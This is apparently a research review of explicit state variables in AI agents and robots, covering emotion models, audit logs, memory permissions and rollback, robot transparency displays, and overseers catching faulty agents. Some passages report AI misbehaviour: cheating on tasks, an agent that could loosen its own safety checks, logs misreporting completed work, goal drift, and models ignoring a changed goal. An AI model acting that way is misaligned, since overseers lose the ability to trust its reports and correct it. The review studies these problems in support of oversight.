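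Fu and colleagues compared their characters with versions from Generative Agents that had no emotion variable, using three language models as judges. Communication scores rose by about 30 per cent on average, and emotional continuity scores roughly doubled. Human raters largely agreed with the judges. Believability rose for the more capable models playing the characters and fell for the smallest. Empathy rose by 28 per cent for GPT-5.2 but fell by about 6 per cent for a version of Grok 4, perhaps because that model focused too much on its own character's feelings and too little on the other character's.

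This is good evidence that adding the whole emotion system changes what the characters say. It is weaker evidence for control, because the experiment compared characters with and without the system rather than different settings of the same variable. In an earlier experiment that Fu and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing control. They switched the emotion assigned to agents in group discussions, and about half of the agents' decisions changed.

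### A crowd that writes its own mood

In Sentipolis, the designers specified how emotions fade, but *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) leaves more of the write step to the model. It simulates crowds in which alarm or joy can spread. Earlier crowd models used equations to pass emotion from one person to the next, and Durupinar left out those equations to see whether emotion would still spread.

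About every three seconds, the model receives a description of what an agent can see, hear and feel, along with the agent's personality, current mood and six most recent memories. It returns targets for valence (how pleasant the agent's mood is) and arousal. It also chooses the agent's facial expression, gesture, voice and movement, and writes a short private rationale. The scaffold then moves the stored mood halfway to the targets. If valence is 0.4 and the model returns −0.8, valence falls to −0.2. If the model returns −0.8 again, valence falls to −0.5.

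Alarm spread outwards from the first frightened agents as a travelling front, and the share of alarmed agents levelled off above zero. Whether an ambiguous alarm caused a panic depended on the personalities in the crowd. The results also depended on which language model produced the appraisals. Upgrading the model would therefore replace part of the write step, and the same events might no longer produce a valence of −0.5.

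An overseer's changes would not last long here. Suppose she sets a panicking agent's valence to 0, but the model keeps returning −0.8. The valence will be −0.4 after one appraisal and −0.6 after two. Her change might affect the value the model returns, since the prompt includes the current mood, but the prompt also describes people screaming nearby, which may keep that value negative.

The stored mood also can't cause the behaviour that appears with it. When an agent starts to scream, a single model call produces both the scream and the new target for valence, so the new value can affect only later calls. An inspector who saw valence fall as the screaming began might conclude that valence controlled the voice, when both changes came from how the model interpreted the scene. The forecasting agent that updates its belief and picks its action in a single call has the same weakness.

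### A mood with inertia

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, takes the write step away from the language model altogether. The aim is to stop a chatbot from switching abruptly between warmth and coldness. The scaffold keeps values for valence, arousal and dominance, and updates them with fixed equations. After every turn, VADER, a program that scores text using a list of emotional words, produces an estimate â of the emotion in the conversation. The scaffold then updates the stored mood a and its velocity u:

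u(t+1) = μ u(t) + (1 − μ)(â(t) − a(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)

The inertia μ determines how much of the previous velocity carries over. At μ = 0, the equations reduce to a(t+1) = â(t), so the mood is just the estimate from the turn before. With more inertia, it starts to change more slowly but is also harder to stop. If a neutral agent meets a run of hostile turns that VADER scores at −0.5 each, its valence changes as follows:

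| Hostile turns so far | μ = 0 | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| 6 | −0.50 | −0.74 | −0.41 |
| 8 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.59 |

With inertia, valence can fall well below the score of anything in the conversation. An inspector who saw −0.74 might look for a particularly vicious remark and find none. She can still predict the next value exactly if she has the mood, the velocity and the next estimate.

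Subaharan tested a small model (7 billion parameters) in a scripted 25-turn conversation about philosophy. The script turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Recovery meant that valence rose above zero at some point after its lowest value:

| Condition | Runs that recovered | Average recovery turn |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | none |
| Inertia 0 | 5 of 5 | 14 |
| Inertia 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 |
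| Inertia 0.95 | 0 of 5 | none |

Subaharan concludes that a stored mood makes recovery possible and that too much inertia prevents it. The first claim is doubtful because, without a stored mood, valence stayed near zero throughout, leaving little to recover from. At inertia 0 the mood reflects only one turn, so the better score there can't come from longer memory. The second claim is convincing, at least for the mood variable, because a mood with that much inertia changes direction slowly.

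The main weakness is that the outcome measured was valence itself. The equations fix how valence responds to VADER's estimates, whatever the chatbot writes. The model's replies are part of the text that VADER scores, but the results hardly varied between runs, even though the model's sampling did. This suggests that the script determined most of valence's path, in which case the five runs would be closer to one run repeated five times.

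Subaharan checked whether the mood affected the text by giving the model one fixed prompt with different emotional settings. The replies differed in tone and assertiveness, but the paper describes this only qualitatively. To find out whether the chatbot became warmer after turn 14, people would have to rate the replies without seeing the mood values. Other experiments test influence more directly by changing a table of state values in the prompt and measuring the model's choices.

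### Springdrift

Most of these systems aim to make characters more lifelike, but *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an assistant designed to be audited. It runs continuously for one operator, answering email, doing research and carrying out scheduled work. It keeps separate stores for facts, tasks, larger goals, past cases and emotional readings, among others, so the operator can look up its current goals without searching through its conversations.

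The program adds records to these stores but does not change or delete them in normal use. It works out the current state by replaying the records in order. Another log covers every language-model call, tool use, safety-check decision and job passed to a sub-agent. Its entries form a tree, so an auditor can start from a message and follow everything the agent did in response. The program also saves a copy of the whole state every five minutes by default. An operator can compare two copies to see which facts the agent added in between, or restore an earlier one.

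Brady demonstrates this with a task from 28 March. The log shows that the agent sent it to Claude Opus 4.6 and made six model calls and five tool calls in 56 seconds. An auditor can reconstruct these steps without access to the running agent. The log does not show why the model chose each step, because that depends on its activations.

The agent also has five emotional readings from 0 to 100: desperation, calm, confidence, frustration and pressure. Ordinary code computes them from the agent's recent activity and puts them in the next prompt. Desperation rises when the agent retries a failed tool, when tools fail often, and most of all when the safety check on finished replies (the "output gate") rejects its work. Confidence depends on how often recent work succeeded and whether the agent found similar past cases. Pressure combines the other four:

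pressure = 0.45 × desperation + 0.25 × frustration + 0.15 × (100 − confidence) + 0.15 × (100 − calm)

Calm changes slowly. Each cycle, the program sets a target of 85, minus 15 for each failed tool call and 20 for each rejection, and moves calm 15 per cent of the way towards it. Two rejections lower the target to 45, but an agent whose calm is 85 drops only to 79 in that cycle. Brady intended calm to reflect sustained trouble rather than a single bad cycle.

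These formulas avoid the mistake with the pharmacist's health because code can count rejections exactly. But calling a count of retries and rejections "desperation" suggests something about the model's internal condition. Brady chose the name because Anthropic's researchers had found representations of emotion inside a model and linked desperation to cheating on tasks. Springdrift has no access to those representations, and Brady acknowledges that the link is an extrapolation. Brady also notes that the readings stay normal if the model is under internal pressure but its work looks clean. An overseer worried about hidden cheating would most need a warning in that case.

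Brady deliberately kept the readings from controlling the safety checks. An earlier design would have let the readings adjust the checks' thresholds, but an agent that could relax its own checks when desperate could easily take shortcuts. The model now receives the readings and a list of possible responses, such as reducing the scope of the task, asking the operator, or doing nothing. No experiment measured how the model's behavior changes when only one reading changes.

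The evaluation covers a single copy of the agent with one operator over 23 days, and the agent ran on 19 of them. Brady did not remove any component to see what difference it made, and chose the examples of good behaviour by hand. Some of the examples also show that complete logging is difficult. On 15 March the agent found that the previous day's detailed records were missing. On 28 March it found completed work that the log still listed as pending and as having used no tokens. It also discovered that questions from a sub-agent had entered its input as if the operator had typed them, so the log attributed them to the wrong source.

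The paper gives conflicting accounts of how well the emotional readings worked. In April a bug made the output gate reject every reply, even one-word acknowledgements. In one appendix, Brady reports that desperation rose from 0 to 80 over two cycles while calm stayed at 83, and presents this as a success. In another, Brady reports that the readings showed calm during such a failure because they did not yet include the output gate, which a later version corrected. If both passages describe the same fault, as they appear to, they can't both describe what the operator saw at the time. Brady may have recomputed the readings after the correction. A log of which version of the formula produced each reading would show whether that happened.

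### Who may write, correct and roll back stored state

A Springdrift operator can see who or what wrote a record, at least when the log is right. In many agents, a person, a web page and the model itself can all add text to the same memory, and later prompts may treat every entry alike. Ding and colleagues argue that a scaffold should give different writers different powers:

| Source | What it may supply | Limit on its authority |
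|---|---|---|
| The user who owns the agent | Preferences, permissions, corrections, deletion requests | Only within the stated scope and while the permission is current |
| A collaborator | Shared facts, proposals, edits | Depends on the person's role |
| Web pages, emails, tool results | Observations | May report facts but not leave lasting instructions |
| The agent's own reflection | Lessons, skills, policies | Only after a check, and with a way to undo them |
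| An administrator | Rules on retention, logging and access | May restrict what users and agents can do |

Agents often write most of their stored memories themselves. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by Dash and colleagues of 2,050 memories from real use, which found that the system had created 96 per cent of them without the user's authorisation. An overseer who checked only the entries she had approved would miss nearly all of the stored memories.

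Correcting an entry may not change what the agent does. In another result cited by the survey, agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they recalled them. The corrected variable was accurate but had too little influence on the agent's behavior. One proposed remedy turns corrections into rules that ordinary code checks before the agent can finish a task, so compliance no longer depends on how much attention the model pays to a written correction.

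Deleting an entry is harder still, because the scaffold may have copied it into summaries, search indexes and learned skills. ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, but they have to delete the original chat and any related file separately. The problem is worse when records never change, as in Springdrift. If an operator asks the agent to forget a home address, the original entry remains on disk and in the saved copies. An auditor would want the entry kept, though the person who lives at that address might want it removed.

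Rollback means undoing a bad entry and whatever the agent did because of it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, but only 27 offer any form of rollback, and none of those reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on rollback and related topics, so such work probably is rare. Restoring an old copy of the state does not unsend an email. It can also cause new harm, because a restored agent may repeat a payment with a slightly different request, which the bank treats as a new payment.

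Named variables are useful for tracking permissions. Suppose an agent that books deliveries for the campus robot gains access to the laboratory building in May and loses it in June. A plain-text memory would contain both the message granting access and the one revoking it, and the model would have to find them and work out which still applies. With a field set to "laboratory access: revoked", the model can look up the current permission directly, and ordinary code can use the field to block a booking.

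Ding and colleagues tested this idea in a small pilot, with cases such as a revoked permission, a deletion request and a malicious instruction in a tool result. A program with explicit fields for permissions, deletions and conflicts met all 15 requirements. Three systems that stored the events as text and used a small language model to read them met 7 each. They usually identified whether a value had been deleted, but failed to report the current version of a permission or to block a task that relied on an old one. Two systems that condensed the events into short facts met only 4 and 3, because condensing discarded details such as who had supplied the information.

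The perfect score means little by itself, since the program applied the test's own rules. The main comparison also used a single language model with only 7 billion parameters. Three others of similar size did no better when given all the events as text, but a much stronger model might infer more from that text. Ding and colleagues describe a more informative experiment that would add the missing fields to the systems that failed and run the same cases again.

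*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separates errors in writing permissions to memory from errors in using them. The benchmark follows permissions as people grant, revoke and replace them, and checks whether the agent's memory still matches that history. It then replaces a wrong memory with the correct one while holding the later steps fixed. If the agent now behaves properly, the error was in writing the memory. If it still misbehaves, correcting the memory was not enough, and engineers have to look at how the agent uses it.

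## Do people understand an agent better when they see its variables?

Seeing an agent's variables helps an overseer only if she draws the right conclusions from them. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether members of the public could do this with R5, a small tracked robot. Some people watched only the robot, while others also saw a display of its drives. Both groups then described what the robot was doing.

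### The R5 robot

R5 searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. A programmer wrote its plan, which has six drives. The drives are prioritised goals with triggers, unlike those of homeostatic learners, which measure distance from a set point. A higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one at any time.

| Drive, highest priority first | Trigger | What R5 does |
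|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is near an obstacle and due for a rest | Shuts down for a fixed time to save battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving without scanning ahead | Starts scanning |
| Detect Human | It has travelled some way since it last found a person, there is something ahead, and its heat sensor picks up warmth | Moves and flashes coloured lights to make the person move about |
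| Emergency Avoid | Its infrared sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | It is not asleep | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

The priority of Sleep starts very low and rises with time. R5 sleeps only beside an obstacle, because someone could trip over it in the open.

The program that selects R5's behaviour also reports each step over wifi, so the reports are unlikely to lose their connection to the behaviour, as the delivery robot's old goal field did. Software called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and lights up the parts in use. For the video, the researchers hid the lower branches, so viewers saw little more than the names of the six drives lighting up, with no explanation.

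The names are less reliable. "Detect Human" lights up when R5 senses warmth and tries to confirm that a person is there, but an animal moving around in front of it would also pass the test.

### What people said the robot was doing

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with a researcher and various objects. For 23 of them, the video included the display. All 45 then explained in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know who had seen the display scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum total of 6.

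The second experiment took place at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the real robot for at least three minutes. The display was on for 27 of the adults.

| | Video, no display | Video, display | Live, no display | Live, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of their account (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
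| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant in both experiments. For the video, t(43) = 2.86 and p = 0.0065, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if the display had no effect. For the live robot, t = 3.39 and p = 0.0013. (The paper gives this test 55 degrees of freedom, when 55 people in two groups should give 53, but the conclusion is the same.)

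People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. About two thirds of viewers who watched the video without the display said they understood the robot's objective, but that group averaged less than 2 points out of 6. The display had little effect on whether people said they understood the objective in the video experiment (p = 0.67), but a large effect in the live experiment (p = 0.0011).

Many people who could see the display still misunderstood the robot, R5, including some with degrees in science or engineering. One thought R5 might be mapping the area to throw something into a bucket, and another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture.

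A fourth question asked why the robot stopped every so often. The display lit up Sleep whenever R5 shut down, but only one person in the video experiment gave sleep as the reason. Wortham and colleagues judged the question ambiguous, because R5 also pauses to scan, and left it out of the scores. For the live experiment they reworded it to ask about the times when all the lights went out. Only six people answered correctly, so even a plainly labelled variable that lit up at the right moment did not help most people understand why the robot stopped.

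### How far to trust the scores

The display very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about 0.5 to 2.6 points in the video experiment and 0.7 to 2.6 in the live one. The live score is also hard to interpret because the paper gives its maximum as 6, but with the reworded question included there are four questions, which should make the maximum 8.

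One researcher marked all the answers, and nobody else marked them to check that the marks were consistent. The marks were coarse, which is adequate for detecting a large difference, but the marker could have guessed a person's group from an answer that repeated the words on the display. In the live experiment, the researchers switched the display on and off for periods of the day instead of assigning people individually. The visitors who saw it were on average eight years younger, and nine of them had science or engineering degrees, compared with five in the other group. These differences probably don't explain the result, since the better-matched video groups showed a similar gain.

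A more serious problem is that the display contained some of the answers. Someone with no idea what R5 was for could see "Detect Human" light up as the coloured lights flashed, and write that the robot was looking for people. These labels help a visitor, but the experiment can't separate their effect from anything people learned by watching the drives change. Nor did anybody have to predict what R5 would do next. McDermott's renaming test could be applied by showing a third group the same display with the drives labelled G1 to G6. Any improvement would then have to come from the pattern of activity.

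### Did the display make the robot seem to think?

Wortham and colleagues expected that people who saw how R5 worked would be less inclined to describe it in mental terms. But in the video experiment, 15 of the 23 people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who didn't see it. The researchers suggest that people assume finding one's way around a room is easy, and that participants were surprised by how many steps the robot went through.

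The result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.050, and it would have missed the usual threshold if one person with the display had answered no instead of yes. The difference was much smaller in the live experiment (p = 0.50). Answering "yes" also may not have been a mistake, because the question did not define thinking, and a person might reasonably use the word for choosing between six drives. The belief that R5 was about to throw something into a bucket is much better evidence of over-attribution, because R5 lacks that ability.

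In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) put the display in a phone app, which showed the drives of the robot, R5, beside it when the user pointed the camera at it. In a study of 45 people, about half of each group, with and without the app, said the robot was thinking, but those with the app rated it as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 out of 5), livelier and friendlier. It may have seemed livelier because the app shows that R5 constantly selects behaviours even when it is standing still. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, 108 observers rated another robot as warmer when it combined inner speech and emotions to express its progress in learning. Displays of internal state can therefore make people like a machine more, whether or not they understand it better.

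In the phone study, Rotsidis and colleagues wanted to test whether the app gave people a more accurate picture of R5, but they quote only some of the participants' descriptions and do not score them. Some people with the app mentioned that R5 detects humans, while none of those quoted from the other group did. However, people in both groups described it as "occasionally taking pictures", and R5 has no camera. Of the 20 people with the app, 17 would trust such a robot at home, compared with 11 of the 20 without it. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app reassured people that R5 could not record them, but at least one person with the app evidently did not realise this.

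### Speech, a bee costume and a model brain

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the R5 robot announce its selected behaviours aloud, for situations where a screen would be impractical. This improved people's understanding about as much as the display did. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), confirmed with larger online samples from several countries that both methods help. But average accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent (3.52 out of 6) in any of the experiments.

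Speech also made people who watched the robot on video much more confident that they understood it. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. An overseer who feels sure she understands a robot has less reason to check it, so a method that raises her confidence more than her accuracy could leave her worse off.

When Wortham gave R5 a simple bee-like cover, people found it more intelligent and likeable. They also described it more accurately, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew attention away from the display, so the display improved their accuracy less than it did without the cover.

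*A window into the robot 'mind'* (Buxton, Kerdegari and colleagues, 2019) describes a more detailed display for MiRo, an animal-like robot whose control system is a simplified model of a mammal's brain. The display shows what MiRo is attending to, how strongly each possible action is competing for control, and the robot's emotion, mood and sleepiness. A person who strokes MiRo can watch its mood rise as its tail wags. The designers hoped the display would correct any belief that MiRo is conscious, but they had not yet tested it on anyone. The R5 results give some reason to doubt that a more detailed display of moods would correct that belief.

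### Explanations built from beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can use its variables to explain itself in sentences, but researchers have mostly measured whether people like the explanations. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations of 11 actions by an agent that cooked pancakes (*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*). Each explanation gave the goal behind the action, the belief that made it possible, or the next step. Explanations that gave the goal were rated slightly higher on average, but the best type depended on the action. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer asked 20 trainees which of four types of explanation they found most useful (*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*). In a later survey, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that explanations that give only one factor are too short, and people particularly like to hear what the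 agent prefers (*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, 2023).

People may like an explanation without it helping them do anything more. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, using a game in which a person and an agent fetch coloured blocks in a set order. The two can't see each other, so they must exchange messages to avoid duplicating work. In one version the agent reported only what it saw and did, with messages such as "I'm going to Room C1". In the other it also gave the goal of each action, such as delivering a light green block.

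The 16 players said they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it stated its goals (6.1 against 5.1 out of 7, p = 0.030). But the teams were no faster, taking 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without. The game may have been simple enough for players to work out the goals themselves. The agent was also competent and cooperative, as several players had assumed from the start. Harbers and colleagues suggest trying a colour-blind agent to see if explanations help people discover and work around its limitations, which would be much closer to an overseer's job.

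*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared giving explanations with giving none. In one of its examples, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the person asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, the answer needs only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

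In a survey of 104 people about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, neither full explanations nor shorter answers produced significantly more trust than no explanation, though the shorter answers produced more trust than the full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less likely to believe the system had done the right thing than people who read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012).

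The systems in the survey were behaving correctly, so these extra doubts were mistaken, though the same doubts might have been useful with a faulty system. A study has to include both working and faulty agents to show whether explanations help people tell the two apart or only change how suspicious people are of agents in general.

### Catching a faulty agent

None of the R5 studies measured whether people could detect a fault. Wortham and colleagues treat understanding a robot as separate from verifying its behaviour, and their robot was working normally. Nearly everyone in both groups of the phone study said R5 was performing as it should, but there was no fault for them to find. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, used a clothes-folding robot that could make mistakes. They found that short explanations in real time scored highest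 for transparency, which is not the same as helping people catch the mistakes. Specialists have found a fault in a Pong-playing agent by inspecting its named variables, but this did not test whether overseers could do so.

The best evidence on fault detection comes from language-model agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, 12 people asked the agent to do several tasks, including working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. In another task, the log showed that the agent had added three items to a food order. The user believed it, but the basket contained two.

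In the second study, 12 people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using three summaries of its work. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second linked statements to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the task's requirements, ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
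|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People who missed an error often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since a sensible series of steps can still contain a wrong price. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents that show users a plan before acting, similarly warns that people may overlook convincing but wrong steps.

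The specification is the closest of the three to a set of named state variables, but its lead is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each summary came with different tasks, some of which may have been easier. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand, so the ticks had no influence on the agent. The ticks weren't always accurate either, because the researchers ticked any requirement that the agent's log said it had met, even if it hadn't.

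For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another group of 12. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are imprecise because the group was so small, but they are a reason not to judge an oversight display by how fast or confident it makes people.

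*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 per cent of failed runs, the log contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs. When they did respond to a problem, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused it, so the problem returned in another form. A person who could see that belief in a named field could correct it directly, but the study did not test whether people would notice it.

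No study here compared how often people catch a faulty agent with and without seeing its named state variables. R5 would suit such an experiment. Visitors would watch either a working robot or a broken one, with the display on or off, and say whether anything was wrong. The result would probably depend on the fault. If the heat sensor were stuck on, "Detect Human" would keep lighting up with nobody in the pen, and an attentive visitor might notice. If the sensor that measures motor current had failed, "Protect Motors" would stay dark, as it does when the motors are fine.

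## Does a language model act on the state it is shown?

A language model can misread the variables it has to act on, just as people can misread a display of them. A programmer wrote the delivery robot's original steering program to look up the goal field on every pass, but when a scaffold writes "battery: 34" into a prompt, nothing forces the model to use the number. It may instead follow an old note or continue the pattern of its earlier actions.

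### Moving files when the locks keep changing

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests this with a small task. An agent manages three log files and a report, each of which is locked or unlocked. It has eight turns, one command each, to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file, and it must leave the report locked. The first message gives the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, the program flips the lock on a random file and tells the agent which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can work this out from the history, which stays in the prompt, or use a turn to check.

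The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which let users turn written reasoning on or off. When the agents reasoned before each command, 1 to 5 per cent of their attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file. Without reasoning, the figure was 23 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

Agents that behave differently soon end up in different situations, which makes whole runs hard to compare. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore saved 400 decision points for each model and had the model choose its next command several times from each point, changing only the text just before the command. In one version, that text was an accurate table of every file's lock and location.

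| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different run | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

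The table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule but did not reduce their number. Over the same 400 prompts, Qwen3-8B made 32 attempts on locked files with the table and 21 without it. The table also led the model to issue 148 move commands instead of 79 and to check files 18 times instead of 155. Its attempts on unlocked files, which the task allows, rose from 22 to 69. The agent therefore got more done, but an overseer who had added the table to prevent violations would have seen slightly more of them. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number of violations hardly changed.

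When asked whether a particular file was locked, the models read the answer from the table almost perfectly, but they still tried to move files that it listed as locked. To follow the rule, a model also has to connect it to the state, and its own reasoning seems to help with that. In the full runs without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 attempts on locked log files. In 106 of them, the last stated value was "locked" and nothing had flipped since, so the model didn't have to work out whether the file was locked.

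Mouseli and Moayedi tested the table only with reasoning switched off. Many current agents reason before they act, and a model that reasoned about an accurate table might do better than it would with only the table or only reasoning.

### Notes that have gone out of date

A state variable becomes outdated when the write step misses an event. Mouseli and Moayedi tested something similar with the models' own notes. For each model, they picked 75 points at which an earlier reply had correctly said that a file was unlocked (for example, "beta.log is unlocked"). They then announced that the file was now locked, so moving it would break the rule.

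With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 10 of the 75 cases when the prompt kept only its past commands, and in 31 when the prompt also kept the outdated note. The announcement made little difference, since the model moved the file in 36 cases when there had been no flip and the note was still correct. The outdated note did not make Qwen3.5-9B move the newly locked file more often. It did so 20 times without the note and 17 times with it.

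Deleting all notes from the prompt would not clearly be safer, because keeping a correct note that a file was locked reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3 of 75 for Qwen3-8B and from 10 to 0 for Qwen3.5-9B.

With reasoning on and the outdated note still in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B moved the newly locked file only once in 75 cases, but Qwen3-8B did so 21 times. In all 21, the file's lock status had also changed earlier, and the model often seemed to confuse the two announcements. Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4". In a fresh run, this cut Qwen3-8B's errors from 26 to 13, although the labels gave no information about which files were locked. A scaffold could do much the same by storing the time of each change next to the value.

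### Swapping the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the models act on their written reasoning. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning within each pair.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in none when it was locked. When the file was locked but the reasoning came from the unlocked version, the model moved it in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs both when it was unlocked and the model used its own reasoning, and when it was locked and the reasoning was swapped. Both models followed the swapped reasoning even though the history above it showed that the file was locked. In a harder version where the lock had flipped once, swapping the reasoning still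 redirected Qwen3-8B in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 with its own reasoning, but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

The experimenters changed only the stated value in the model's reasoning, for example from "alpha.log: locked" to "alpha.log: unlocked". This changed whether the model moved the file in just one pair. One edited text read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)". The model had already written its plan before the edit, and it followed that plan. If an overseer corrects a value after the model has planned around it, the model might likewise follow its old plan, so the overseer should have it reason again from the corrected value.

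An overseer can't rely on asking the model what the state is. After the state flipped, Qwen3-8B without reasoning tended to give the old value. Mouseli and Moayedi also copied activations from the locked version of a history into the unlocked version, a few words at a time, to find which parts of the prompt carried the information about the lock. For the move command in Qwen3-8B, the history after the original statement of the lock accounted for up to 57 per cent of the difference between the two versions. For the answer to "Is it locked?", that history accounted for at most 19 per cent, while the words of the question accounted for up to 72 per cent. The answer and the action depend on different parts of the prompt, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the action will be correct.

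These experiments used two small models from one developer and one environment with four files. One condition produced 21 violations the first time and 18 when repeated, so small differences between the counts mean little. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes with so few files, so the percentages are not a guide to how often current agents ignore their state. Researchers experimenting with larger models have mostly studied written goals and rules.

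### Needs and goals over long runs

A need is harder to act on than a lock because the agent has to keep it in balance throughout the run. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini explicit needs and targets in simple text environments, with 10 trials of 100 steps. The models could keep a single need near its target. With two needs, they often behaved sensibly for many steps, then began to increase one without limit and neglect the other. In some runs, the model began to oscillate, imitating its own earlier actions.

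Pihlakas had argued that bounded needs give an agent less reason to go to extremes. In these runs the prompt stated the bounds and the models seemed to understand them, but they stopped keeping to them. A language model given a set point only in its prompt has not been trained to stay near it, as a drive-based learner has. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may stay within the bounds for longer.

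Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found some drift in every agent they tested, partly because the agents increasingly continued patterns in their own history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages an investment fund, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) tells it to maximise profit. Other messages press it to reduce emissions instead. The drift score compares the money in stocks that serve the goal with the money in stocks that work against it:

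drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money for the goal − money against it) / total money

A fund with 80 per cent of its money in the right stocks has a drift of 0.2. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at almost zero.

The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal. The goal in the system prompt had not changed, but several models continued with the bad investments, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. Some of the others appeared to identify the goal but still failed to pursue it. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, models put new money into stocks that fit the new goal but did not sell the stocks they already held that didn't fit it.

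Menon and colleagues also tried to redirect agents by changing their stated goal, as an overseer might. After each model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they rewrote its system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal, without telling the model about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning mostly switched.

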